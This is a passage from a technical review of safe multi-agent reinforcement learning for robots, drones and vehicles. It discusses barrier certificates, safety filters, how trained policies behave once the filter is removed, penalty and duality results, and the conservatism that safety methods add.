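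The theorem also assumes that an agent can work out its worst future margin from its own observation. But two situations with different outcomes can look the same to an agent, for example when another agent is approaching from just outside sensing range in only one of them. A certificate based only on the present observation can't distinguish the two, and giving the network a memory of earlier observations doesn't help if the other agent has never been in range.

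### What did DGPPO achieve?

Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO with three agents in each of seven environments, drawn from three simulators. Four were navigation tasks in which agents detected obstacles with simulated laser sensors (LiDAR). In two others, agents pushed a box or package from the inside, and in the last they turned a heavy bar to a target angle. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and tested each trained policy from 32 starting conditions.

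The competing methods were InforMARL with various collision penalties and MAPPO-Lagrangian with various multiplier settings. In every environment, DGPPO had the lowest task cost among the methods with a safety rate close to 100%. It used the same settings throughout, whereas the best penalty or multiplier varied by task. In the line-forming task, the pattern was similar with five and seven agents.

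The comparison gave all methods the same number of updates, so DGPPO had twice as much data. To check whether this explained its advantage, Zhang and colleagues doubled the data for the three best competitors in the bar-turning task, and DGPPO still did better.

Another test shows the advantage of not depending on a nominal controller. An agent had to reach a goal behind a large obstacle. With GCBF+, it stopped in front of the obstacle because stopping was the safe action closest to driving straight ahead. With DGPPO, it drove around the obstacle. Since both agents had to avoid the same obstacle, the method caused the deadlock, not the safety requirement.

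The DGPPO paper also tests different values of the gain a, which was normally 0.3. With a = 0, V may never fall, so agents behaved conservatively and had a high task cost. With a = 1.2, the policy was unsafe, as the theory predicts. The condition then becomes V(x′) ≥ −0.2 V(x), which lets an agent go from V = 0.1 to V = −0.02 in one step. Varying the gain between 0.075 and 0.6 made no significant difference. The gain probably matters less here than in many hand-designed filters because V already accounts for how the agents will brake and steer.

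In the package-pushing task, using the present margin h as the barrier instead of V lowered the safety rate by about 15%. This hand-made barrier stays positive until a collision, so it may still be positive when it is too late to brake. The safety rate was even lower when Zhang and colleagues removed the barrier condition and only required h to be at least 0.

DGPPO was trained with eight agents in a navigation task. Its safety rate was 100% with eight agents and between 98.2% and 99.2% with 16 to 512 agents. At 512 agents, the rate was 98.5%, so seven or eight agents broke the constraint in an average run. Agent density in these tests was the same as in training. Zhang and colleagues state that DGPPO can't handle much higher densities. This limit may partly explain its near-collisions in Choi and colleagues' harder eight-drone test.

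### The gap between the theorem and the trained network

DGPPO's theorem guarantees safety if the barrier condition holds at every state, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to achieve by learning. Training produces a network that approximates V and a policy that approximately satisfies the condition at sampled states.

The theorem also assumes the exact V. If the true worst margin is −0.01 and the network predicts 0.01, an agent can satisfy the learned condition and still collide. Correcting actions during a run, as Qin and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because the correction uses the same inaccurate function. GCBF+ dropped this correction because agents would have to exchange their actions several times per step, and because it doesn't work when actions have limits.

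The values come from finite runs. A run of 128 steps can show that a state is unsafe, but not that agents would have stayed safe after that. This may matter little in tasks where agents come to rest at their goals.

Statistical methods can bound the error on unseen data, but only under assumptions about where the data come from. Qin and colleagues derive a bound that applies to runs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When the policy changes, the agents visit different states, so Qin and colleagues repeatedly collect new data with the latest policy. They argue that the difference between the training data and the states the agents visit becomes negligible once training has settled. This is reasonable for the training environment, but agents that later fly in a denser or differently arranged space will again visit new states.

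The gap is wider for larger teams. DGPPO's theorem for teams of any size requires the condition to hold for as many agents as can fit within slightly more than twice the sensing radius, which is about 360 agents in the two-dimensional navigation tasks. DGPPO was trained with only eight agents, so the theorem doesn't explain how it controlled 512 in tests, although those tests do show that it generalizes well.

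### Checking a learned certificate

Formal verification could close the gap by proving the barrier condition for whole regions of states at once. Consider a cart that approaches a wall, can brake at 0.5 m/s² and must stay at least 0.5 m away. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed, and suppose a very small network has learned

h = d − 0.5 − max{0, v}

If the cart brakes fully while moving forward, dh/dt is 0.5 − v. With α = 1, the barrier condition becomes d − 2v ≥ 0. For distances from 2 to 2.5 m and speeds from 0.5 to 1 m/s, the smallest value of d − 2v is 2 − 2 = 0, so this one calculation proves the condition for all of the infinitely many states in that range.

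The condition fails at d = 1.5 m and v = 1 m/s, where h is 0 but d − 2v is −0.5. This counterexample shows that h is not a valid barrier function. The cart can still avoid getting too close, because full braking would stop it exactly 0.5 m from the wall. Engineers can add such counterexamples to the training data and train the network again.

Real certificates have many more units. If these are ReLU units, which output max{0, input}, h is linear within each region where the same units are active. A program can check these regions one by one, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Linear bound propagation instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the output, layer by layer, for a whole box of states. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the certificate is valid there, the program splits the box and tries again.

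*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses bound propagation to verify learned barrier functions. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) covers both verifying ReLU barrier certificates and searching for counterexamples, especially for high-dimensional systems.

Certificates for teams are hard to check with any such method. For a drone moving in two dimensions with seven neighbors, the certificate depends on 28 numbers, four for each neighbor's relative position and velocity. Splitting each number's range in half once produces 2²⁸ boxes, or about 268 million. Good programs split only where necessary, but Zhang and colleagues point out in the first GCBF paper that verifying neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They call it "difficult, if not impossible"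 to verify that their method always keeps agents safe.

The network in GCBF+ has about 1,800 hidden units and evaluates most of them again for every neighbor. The barrier condition also depends on how the neighbors act, which in turn depends on their own neighbors. Qin and colleagues, GCBF and DGPPO all rely on sampled states instead of a formal check. In 2025, Choi and colleagues still described certifying learned safe sets as an open research topic.

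A certificate for one pair of drones moving in two dimensions depends on only four numbers, the components of their relative position and velocity, so it is much easier to verify than a certificate for the whole team. But a team that relies on pairwise certificates can still reach a state where no joint action satisfies all of them.

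## Can a trained policy stay safe after its filter is removed?

A joint filter needs information from every agent at every step, and it gets slower as the team grows. Gadipudi and colleagues measured the slowdown for simulated robots that choose a new action every 50 milliseconds. Solving the joint quadratic program took 0.3 milliseconds for three agents and 16.9 milliseconds for 20, a third of the available time, not counting the time to collect the data. A learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per agent at every team size.

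The team could run without the filter if its policy learned to propose only actions that the filter would accept, but nothing would then enforce the barrier condition.

### Why switching the filter off usually fails

In the hardest setting that Gadipudi and colleagues tested, three agents had to cross an area with four obstacles. The researchers trained one policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method, while a filter corrected its actions. When they removed the filter, agents collided in 98.3% of test episodes.

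A policy trained with a safety filter may become unsafe when the filter is removed, for two reasons. The first is action aliasing, which leads the critic to credit a dangerous proposed action with the harmless result of the corrected action. The second is that the filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data. Without the filter, a small error can take the agents into a state the policy has never encountered, where its next action may be worse.

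Earlier work on shields found the same problem. In an experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent trained without a shield did better in unshielded tests than all the agents trained with one, even though those agents could lose 100 points for a blocked action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns against suddenly removing a shield that agents have come to rely on too much. It proposes applying the shield less and less often during training, so that agents gradually experience the penalties for unsafe actions.

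### Adding the barrier condition to the reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, keep the filter on throughout training and change the reward instead. Their method is for single robots. If v is the proposed velocity and v_safe the filter's correction, they add the following term to the reward, multiplied by a weight:

min{0, ∇h·v + αh} + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first part penalizes breaking the barrier condition, and the rest penalizes the size of the correction. In the earlier obstacle example, the filter reduces any speed above 0.5 m/s to 0.5 m/s. With σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1 m/s scores −1.13 and one of 0.6 m/s scores −0.14. The robot moves at 0.5 m/s in both cases, but the learner now receives a different score for each proposal.

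Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, using 1,000 random environments. The table shows the success rates:

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter, ordinary reward | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| No filter, barrier reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

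Training with the filter and then removing it was worse than never using one. The barrier reward accounts for almost all of the improvement in the last column, since the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is within sampling error. Adding the filter to the reward sped up training and prevented violations during it. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, the success rate was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the reward alone.

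The method also worked on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 0.3 m high without a filter. But in the simulated task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so the policy had learned to be safer but did not meet a hard constraint. *HULK* (2026), which uses CBF-RL to train humanoid robots, acknowledges that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the barrier guarantee.

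A weaker guarantee is possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) let a backup policy take over whenever the learner proposes an action that is too risky. The learner is trained as if the episode ended there with a penalty. They prove that the learned policy, running without the backup, is at most ε more likely to reach an unsafe state than the backup policy, where ε is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy for this modified task. ε is hard to measure because the best policy's score is unknown.

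The difference between a policy's action and the filter's action is easier to measure. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) showed in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* that a controller trained to imitate a robust barrier-based expert keeps a form of safety guarantee that weakens as the learning error grows. Gadipudi and colleagues extend this idea to teams of agents.

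### Learning from executed actions and from the filter

Their training runs use a joint filter, so the agents carry out only corrected actions. The policy then learns from two sources.

The first source is the record of executed actions and their rewards. The learning method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), applies the critic only to actions that agents have executed. It estimates the value of a good executed action in each situation by giving more weight to better outcomes. For example, if two equally common actions in the same situation have values of 0 and 10, their average is 5, but the estimate with the paper's setting is 7. The policy then learns to imitate the executed actions, with much more weight on those that did better than the estimate. Many alternative methods sample a new action from the policy for every update, and each sample would have to pass through the filter. At the scale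 of these experiments, that would require solving 8,192 quadratic programs per simulation step, or about three seconds of computation.

The second source is the filter. For every update, the algorithm creates 256 states, of which 40% are artificial near-collisions, in which agents are less than 0.6 m from an obstacle, a wall or another agent and heading toward it. The rest are recorded states, half of them with random changes. In each state, a simple controller outputs an action that drives toward the goal, veering sideways near obstacles to avoid deadlock. The filter corrects this action, and the policy learns to imitate the result. This step, called distillation, trains the policy on dangerous states without putting the agents in them.

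Training is centralized, but the policy uses only what one agent can sense within 2.5 or 3 m. It receives a short description of each nearby agent or obstacle, including its direction, relative motion and current margin h. As in GCBF, an attention network handles any number of neighbors, so a policy trained with three agents can run in a team of 20.

### From imitation error to a margin

The guarantee for the unfiltered policy starts from its imitation error e, the distance between its joint action and the filter's. The constraint residual ν measures how far an action falls short of the barrier condition:

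ν = max{0, −(dh/dt + αh)}

If the filter's action satisfies the condition, the policy's action can fall short of it by an amount ν that is limited by e, the difference between the two actions. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that ν is at most e for obstacles and walls, and at most √2·e for a pair of agents, because both agents' actions affect the distance between them.

For robots that control their velocity, the next margin then satisfies

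hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₖ − Δt·νₖ

If the residual never exceeds ν̄ and the run starts in the safe set, it follows that

h ≥ −ν̄/α

at every step, however long the run lasts. The errors don't accumulate because the barrier condition demands recovery once h is negative. At h = −ν̄/α, it requires h to rise at a rate of ν̄. A policy that falls short of this by ν̄ keeps h where it is.

The experiments used α = 3 and Δt = 0.05 seconds. If the residual is 0.3 m/s at every step, each step can reduce the margin by up to 1.5 cm. The bound falls to −1.5 cm after one step, −2.8 cm after two and −8 cm after ten, and never goes below −10 cm. If nothing counteracted these reductions, they could total 15 m over 1,000 steps.

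Whether this is enough depends on the buffer built into h. For pairs of agents, h reaches zero 20 cm before contact, so they can't collide. For obstacles, the buffer is only 7.5 cm, and after nine steps the bound no longer rules out a collision. Agents can therefore tolerate a residual of up to 0.6 m/s toward each other but only 0.225 m/s toward an obstacle.

### From a margin to a collision probability

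Training reduces the average imitation error over the sampled states, but the bound on h requires a limit on ν in the states that agents reach. Gadipudi and colleagues connect the two by assuming coverage, which means that the unfiltered agents visit any set of states at most C times as often as it appears in the distillation samples. If agents spend 2% of their time in narrow gaps and only 0.5% of the samples show such gaps, C must be at least 4. If none of the samples show them, no finite C satisfies the assumption.

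Under this assumption, the probability of being in collision at a given step, for one constraint with buffer ρ, satisfies

P(h < −ρ) ≤ C·E[ν²]/(αρ)²

where the average E is over the distillation samples. For a run of T steps, the bound is T times as large.

The paper presents this as a way to turn the training loss into a safety guarantee, but its measurements show that the bound is too loose for that. For a team of five velocity-controlled agents with four obstacles, the root-mean-square imitation error was 0.49 m/s. Using this error as the limit on the residual gives an obstacle bound far above 100% for a single step. The measured residual was much smaller, about 0.05 m/s, because most imitation errors don't push an agent toward a constraint. With C = 0.83, the highest value measured for obstacles and walls, the bound is about 4% per step and exceeds 100% after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds.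 Guaranteeing a risk below 1% over 1,000 steps would require reducing the residual to about 0.8 mm/s. In tests, this team collided in 0.7% of episodes.

The value of C also comes from running the finished policy without its filter, so the training loss alone doesn't determine the guarantee. Still, across 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, those with a lower loss generally had fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

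### A weaker result for acceleration

For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound is

h ≥ −ν̄/(α₁α₂(1 + α₁Δt)) − Γ

where α₁ and α₂ are the gains of the two-step barrier condition. The extra term Γ allows for motion between commands. It grows with speed and shrinks with the length of the time step.

At the settings used in the experiments, Γ is too large to be useful near obstacles. For an agent passing the smallest obstacle at 2 m/s, the formula gives about 0.44 m, but the buffer is only 0.1 m, so even a policy with no residual isn't proven to avoid the obstacle. The real loss of margin is smaller but still serious. In a simulation designed to be difficult, agents that passed an obstacle at an angle used up 0.08 to 0.1 m of the buffer. The filter also can't provide a safe example to imitate in states where it has to break the condition itself. Gadipudi and colleagues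 therefore rely on tests for these robots, including all the drones they flew.

### What an agent can learn from local observation

A joint filter's correction depends on what both agents propose, but an agent can't observe its neighbor's next proposal. Suppose two velocity-controlled agents can approach each other at no more than a combined 0.5 m/s, and the first proposes 1 m/s toward the second. If the second proposes to stand still, the filter slows the first to 0.75 m/s. If the second also proposes 1 m/s, the filter slows the first to 0.25 m/s. If both cases look the same to the first agent and are equally likely, its best guess is 0.5 m/s, which is wrong by 0.25 m/s either way. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no policy based on local observation can avoid this kind of error, however long it trains.

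A policy can be safe without matching the filter. Each agent can keep to half of the pair's allowance (0.25 m/s in the example), as in the fixed shares of Wang and colleagues. A second proposition shows that no two agents collide as long as any excess over an agent's half stays below αρ/2, which is 0.3 m/s at the paper's settings. In the example, two agents that both guess 0.5 m/s exceed their halves by 0.25 m/s, which is just within the limit.

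This works only if the sensing range is large enough. With a sensing radius of 2.5 m, two agents just out of each other's range each have an allowance of at least 3.0 m/s, which is more than the highest possible speed of 2.83 m/s. An agent can therefore ignore everything it can't sense until the next step. This argument, too, applies only to robots that control their velocity.

### Results without a filter

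The main tests place agents on a circle and send each to the opposite side, so that all of them meet among the obstacles in the middle. Gadipudi and colleagues ran 300 episodes per setting and compared their method with a version of CBF-RL that they adapted to teams. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision and the share of agents that reached their goals, all with local sensing:

| Agents / obstacles | Control | Distillation method: collisions / goals | CBF-RL: collisions / goals |
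|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4 | velocity | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99.3% |
| 1 / 4 | acceleration | 0% / 100% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| 3 / 2 | velocity | 0% / 100% | 5.7% / 37.7% |
| 3 / 2 | acceleration | 0% / 100% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| 3 / 4 | velocity | 0% / 95.4% | 4.7% / 0% |
| 3 / 4 | acceleration | 0% / 93.4% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

The new method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, although 600 of these involved only one agent. With 300 episodes per setting, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%. The adapted CBF-RL is a weak baseline in crowded scenes. With three agents and four obstacles, it reached at most 13% of its goals even with the filter on, so removing the filter wasn't its main problem.

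Agents that observed the whole scene did worse, colliding in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The paper concludes that local sensing is safer, but the agents that observed the whole scene also used a different network. Acceleration-controlled agents that used the attention network with unlimited range also had no collisions, so the network seems to matter more than the sensing range.

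To find out which part of the training makes the policy safe, the researchers removed one part at a time, using acceleration-controlled agents. They also tested each policy with 16 agents, without further training:

| Training | 3 agents, 4 obstacles: collisions / goals | 16 agents, 2 obstacles: collisions / goals |
|---|---|---|
| IQL and distillation (full method) | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
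| IQL only | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| SAC only | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |

Distillation makes the biggest difference to safety. Learning only from executed actions prevents most collisions in the training setting, but it doesn't help in a crowd of 16 agents, because the filtered training data contain no near-collisions in crowds.

Increasing the weight on distillation made agents safer in unfamiliar situations, but they reached fewer of their goals. At a weight of 10, agents reached 97.9% of their goals in the three-agent setting, but 36% of the episodes with 16 agents included a collision. At a weight of 100, the figures were 93.3% and 1.3%. The three-agent tests had no collisions at any weight, so they did not reveal the difference in safety.

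Imitating a cautious filter caused most of the standard policy's missed goals in crowded scenes, at least as far as 300 episodes can show. The policy with the lighter weight reached 97.9% of its goals in the same scenes without a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues instead attribute the 4% to 6% of missed goals to the scenes themselves, because the filter also reaches only 95%.

The acceleration-controlled policy trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. When starts and goals were random, fewer than 1% of episodes with up to 16 agents included a collision, and 3.3% did with 20. On the circle, collisions occurred only in teams of more than 12, and most were with obstacles, where the buffer is smallest. The coverage assumption gives no assurance for teams of more than three, because the distillation samples never contain more agents than that.

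The same kind of policy flew groups of three and five Crazyflie drones without a filter, and 17 of 18 flights succeeded. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. Both had followed their commands accurately, so the policy caused the contact. An extra buffer also helped the successful flights, because the policy treated each obstacle as having a radius of 30 cm instead of 16 cm. In four flights, a drone entered this enlarged zone, which would have counted as a collision in simulation. As in Choi and colleagues' flights, a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions.

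### Making the filter cheaper instead

Agents can also avoid a slow central computation by keeping the filter and each running their own. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, let each car filter its own actions. At every step, the cars broadcast their states and routes once, and each checks that it could still brake to a standstill along its route without hitting anything. As in predictive control, this fallback ensures that the filter never runs out of safe actions. Each car considers only the neighbors it could reach, and the average computing time rose from 3.3 milliseconds with two cars to 8.0 with 50. With 20 or more cars, a central version took longer than the 100-millisecond time step. The cars drove at most 5% slower with their own filters than with the central one.

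Xu and colleagues also continued training a set of unsafe policies with the filter on and a penalty for each correction. In tests without the filter, this training reduced collisions from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometer, or about one every 25 km. With the filter on, there were no collisions. Unlike the drones of Choi and colleagues, the cars didn't become overcautious under the penalty, and more of them reached their destinations than before.

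This filter needs reliable communication without delays, and every car has to use it. A distilled policy has neither requirement, so it suits robots that can't communicate, but there is no longer a proof that every action is safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead keeps the same filter in training and in operation, and the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

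## Must safety cost performance?

Two robots each need 10 seconds for a trip, and both reach a crossing at the same moment. Crossing takes 1 second, and only one robot can safely cross at a time. If they could ignore each other, their trips would take 20 seconds in total. The best safe plan takes 21 seconds, because one robot waits while the other crosses. If each waits for the other, neither robot finishes.

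The safety constraint costs only 1 second here. Any further delay comes from the method:

total delay = (best safe time − best time without the constraint) + (actual time − best safe time)

The first bracket is the performance lost to the constraint itself, and the second is the performance lost because the method is conservative. A controller that takes 27 seconds loses 1 second to the constraint and 6 seconds to the method.

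The best safe time for a real team is usually unknown. Comparing two safe methods therefore gives only a lower bound on the slower one's conservatism, such as the 12.34 seconds in Choi and colleagues' flights. The comparison doesn't reveal any weakness that both methods share.

### Where the other delays come from

Conservatism has at least five sources, and they need different remedies:

| Source | What happens at the crossing | What can reduce it |
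|---|---|---|
| Worst-case assumptions | A robot stops far away in case the other speeds up | Communication, if the other robot commits to a plan |
| Missing information | A robot slows down because it can't see whether another is coming | Communication or better sensors |
| Shortsighted filtering | Both robots brake to a halt because braking is the smallest correction | Computing, to plan further ahead, or data, to train the policy with the filter |
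| Undersized safe set | The controller keeps the crossing clear for 3 seconds when 1 is enough | Computing, or data for a learned certificate |
| Learning error | A robot waits at an empty crossing | Data and longer training |

Data can't replace communication under a hard constraint. If a robot's sensors give the same reading whether or not another robot is coming, recorded runs can show how often one comes, but the robot still has to be ready for one every time it gets that reading. Knowing the frequency would help if the constraint were instead a budget on expected collisions, which allows rare ones.

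Khan and Subramanian (2023) note in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* that planning for more than two agents with local observation is NEXP-complete, even over a limited number of steps. Any exact method will therefore become slow on some problems as they grow.

The five losses don't simply add up. If both robots wait forever, either a commitment from one of them or a planner that looks a few seconds ahead would be enough to remove the whole delay, so the delay can't be meaningfully divided between the two causes.

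### Learning behind a perfect filter

The earlier result that a perfect filter doesn't reduce reward comes from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. The theorem covers one agent that sees the full state. It assumes that every run starts in the largest safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter don't change over time.

The proof compares two equations for V(s), the best return from state s. In the filtered environment, the agent may propose any action a, and the filter executes φ(s, a):

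V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The best safe policy chooses directly among the safe actions:

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same executed actions, so the two equations have the same solution. If a learned policy's return is within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the filter stays on.

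The theorem describes the end of training and puts no limit on how long training takes, so it is compatible with the lost exploration and action aliasing described earlier, which can slow learning or stop it early.

The paper also reports experiments with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard test tasks. In one task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The car's observations had 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to calculate the reachability value function on a grid, so the researchers trained a network to approximate it, along with a fallback policy that avoids collisions.

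One filter relied only on the learned value function, and it reduced violations but didn't eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car came almost to a standstill within 100 steps. With this second filter, the car had no violations during training in either task, across five random seeds.

Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as an unfiltered learner whose runs ended at the first violation. In the circle task, the filter with simulated stops led to clearly higher reward. The unfiltered learner could have chosen the same safe policy, so it must have fallen short of its own optimum. Filtering can apparently help training by preventing crashes that would end a run.

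These results support training with a permissive filter, but neither filter was perfect. The filter that simulates stops rejects an action whenever its fallback policy can't stop the car in time, even if another maneuver would be safe.

### When a large enough penalty works

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a finite penalty can also recover the best safe policy. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a single upper limit T on how long an agent can postpone failure once it has left the largest safe set. A penalty p at the moment of failure then lowers the return from every state outside the set by at least pγᵀ. Runs that stay inside never incur it. Once p is large enough, leaving the set is never optimal, and the best policies for the penalized problem are exactly the best safe policies. Raising the penalty further doesn't change them.

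The required penalty can be very large if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end. A badly designed reward gives it 1 unit per second while it falls off the near end, and the penalty applies when it hits the ground. Suppose the shelf is 1 m long, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s, and a reward one second ahead counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. By the paper's formula, the penalty must exceed about 4.4 for a fall of one second, 295 for five seconds and 43,900 for ten. Discounting has much less effect on an agent with more foresight. With γ = 0.99 and a collision that becomes unavoidable 20 steps before it happens, it raises the required penalty by only about 22%.

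The penalty needed for safety also depends on the reward design. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay in orbit at a certain distance. Any positive penalty was enough when the satellite earned reward only for holding the right position at rest, but it needed a penalty of 111 when it earned reward for being near the right distance at any velocity, even on its way to a crash.

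In the Def-MARL tests, heavier penalties made agents safer but greatly raised the task cost. Much of that increase may have come from training, because the theorem shows that a large penalty needn't make the best policy more cautious than the constraint requires. However, the theorem doesn't cover these agents, because they used neural networks and local observation.

The result is weaker when the dynamics are random. In the earlier example, the penalty had to exceed 2,000 to deter the delivery robot when the collision probability was 0.001. At a probability of 0.00001, it would have to exceed 200,000. If the robot can make the risk arbitrarily small and still gain 2 units, no finite penalty is enough.

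The result also depends on allowing no failures. If the budget allows some, the best policy may have to mix safe and risky actions, as at the delivery robot's crossing, and the right penalty doesn't make the permitted mixture score higher than other mixtures. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the budget allows the risky action 10% of the time, but at the right penalty every frequency from 0% to 100% scores the same.

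### When the right price works

For each price λ on violations, with expected reward J, expected cost C and budget d as in the Lagrangian method, let

g(λ) = max over π of [ J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) ]

The dual function g is never below the best reward within the budget, because the penalty term subtracts nothing from the reward of a policy that keeps to the budget. The difference between the lowest value of g and the best reward within the budget is the duality gap. If the gap is positive, no Lagrange multiplier makes the penalized problem equivalent to the constrained one.

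*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent if some policy stays strictly below the budget. The proof uses the share of discounted time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares. For one agent, averaging two policies' shares always gives the shares of some policy. The best reward, plotted against the budget, is therefore a concave curve, and a straight line can touch it from above at any budget. The slope of that line is the right penalty per unit of cost.

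The test used a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap nearly vanished when the best path was calculated exactly for each penalty.

Neural networks can represent most policies only approximately. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, the theorem limits the resulting loss to (1 + λ)ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the approximation error and λ is the Lagrange multiplier for a slightly stricter safety budget. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and λ = 10, the loss is at most 1.1 out of a maximum return of 100. With λ = 1,000, the limit is about 100, which is too large to be useful. Constraints on rare but serious failures typically have large multipliers, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for them.

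The proof that there is no gap doesn't cover hard constraints either, because it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the budget. If costs can't be negative, no policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero. This doesn't prove that a gap exists, and Massiani and colleagues give a finite penalty for exactly such a budget.

Worst-case assumptions can create a gap even for one agent. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must meet its constraint under every model in a given range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single model.

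### Which results survive in a team?

The entries for teams in this table follow partly from published proofs and partly from checking each step of the single-agent arguments.

| Result | Several agents, full state | Local observation | Hard constraint | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter costs no reward | holds with a joint filter, can fail with separate ones | fails | holds if some action is safe under every possible disturbance | training error remains, and a learned filter isn't perfect |
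| Finite penalty recovers the safe optimum | holds | recovers at most the best policy that the information allows | holds for deterministic dynamics | open question |
| Zero duality gap | fails | fails | not covered | gap is bounded for one agent |

The duality theorem fails for teams because agents that choose independently can't produce every mixture of joint behavior. Suppose a team earns 1 if exactly one robot enters the crossing, and 0 if both wait or both try to enter and have to stop. Each robot has to go at least half the time on average. A traffic light that picks one robot at random earns 1 every time. Without a shared signal, robots that go with probabilities p and q earn

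p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

on average, which is at most ½ when p and q are both at least ½.

No choice of Lagrange multipliers leads to this solution. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the multipliers on the two robots' requirements. The Lagrangian is 1 + (λ₁ − λ₂)/2 if only the first robot ever goes, and 1 − (λ₁ − λ₂)/2 if only the second ever does. One of these values is always at least 1, so the duality gap is ½. Averaging the two plans gives the traffic light's behavior, which independent robots can't reproduce.

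*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that duality gaps occur and constructs an example with a gap of ¾. It also derives a bound on how far a trained team can exceed its limits. One part of the bound shrinks with more training, but the other is twice the duality gap and doesn't shrink. The paper's alternative algorithm uses no multipliers but has its own error term. It finds the best policy in some of the paper's examples where the Lagrangian method fails, and the reverse happens in others.

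Khan and Subramanian claim the opposite, that the gap is zero for teams with local observation and no shared randomness. The crossing example meets their stated conditions, so the theorem can't hold that generally. Their proof requires the average of two policies to earn at least the average of their rewards. At the crossing, (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) each earn 1, but the policy halfway between them earns only ½.

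*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the gap persists with parameterized policies, such as neural networks, and shows that the team's approximation error is at most the sum of the agents' errors. Ten agents with an error of 0.001 each could have a joint error of up to 0.01.

Hard constraints avoid this problem. If the agents see the full state and must never collide, at least one optimal safe policy is deterministic, and the agents can follow it separately without a shared random signal. At the original crossing, always letting robot A go first achieves the best total of 21 seconds. The penalty theorem still holds with full information for the same reason.

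The filter theorem also holds if one joint filter checks every agent's proposed action, because the team then acts as a single agent. With separate filters, the step that equates the two maxima can fail because the filters can block safe joint actions. For example, Melcer and colleagues' shields give agent A the right of way at a doorway, which blocks the safe joint action in which agent B goes first.

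Letting A go first doesn't reduce performance if both robots cross equally fast. But if A needs 3 seconds to cross and B needs 1, it makes B wait 3 seconds instead of making A wait 1. An engineer can avoid this loss by giving B the right of way, but only by taking travel times into account when designing the filter. The theorem is appealing in practice because it lets engineers design the filter without considering the task. The contracts of Adalat and colleagues are one solution, because the agents learn which arrangement yields the most reward.

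Agents can also learn to go in the wrong order. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) proposes a method that converges to an equilibrium where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy within the constraints. Suppose A, the slow robot, always goes first. B can't enter earlier without a collision, and if A hesitates while B is still waiting for it, A only adds to the delay. The team loses 2 seconds, which it can recover only if both robots change their policies.

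### The cost of missing information

With local observation, a filter has to reject every action that would be unsafe in any state matching the observation. It therefore blocks some actions that are safe in the actual state. No learning method can recover all of the performance this loses, as another version of the crossing shows.

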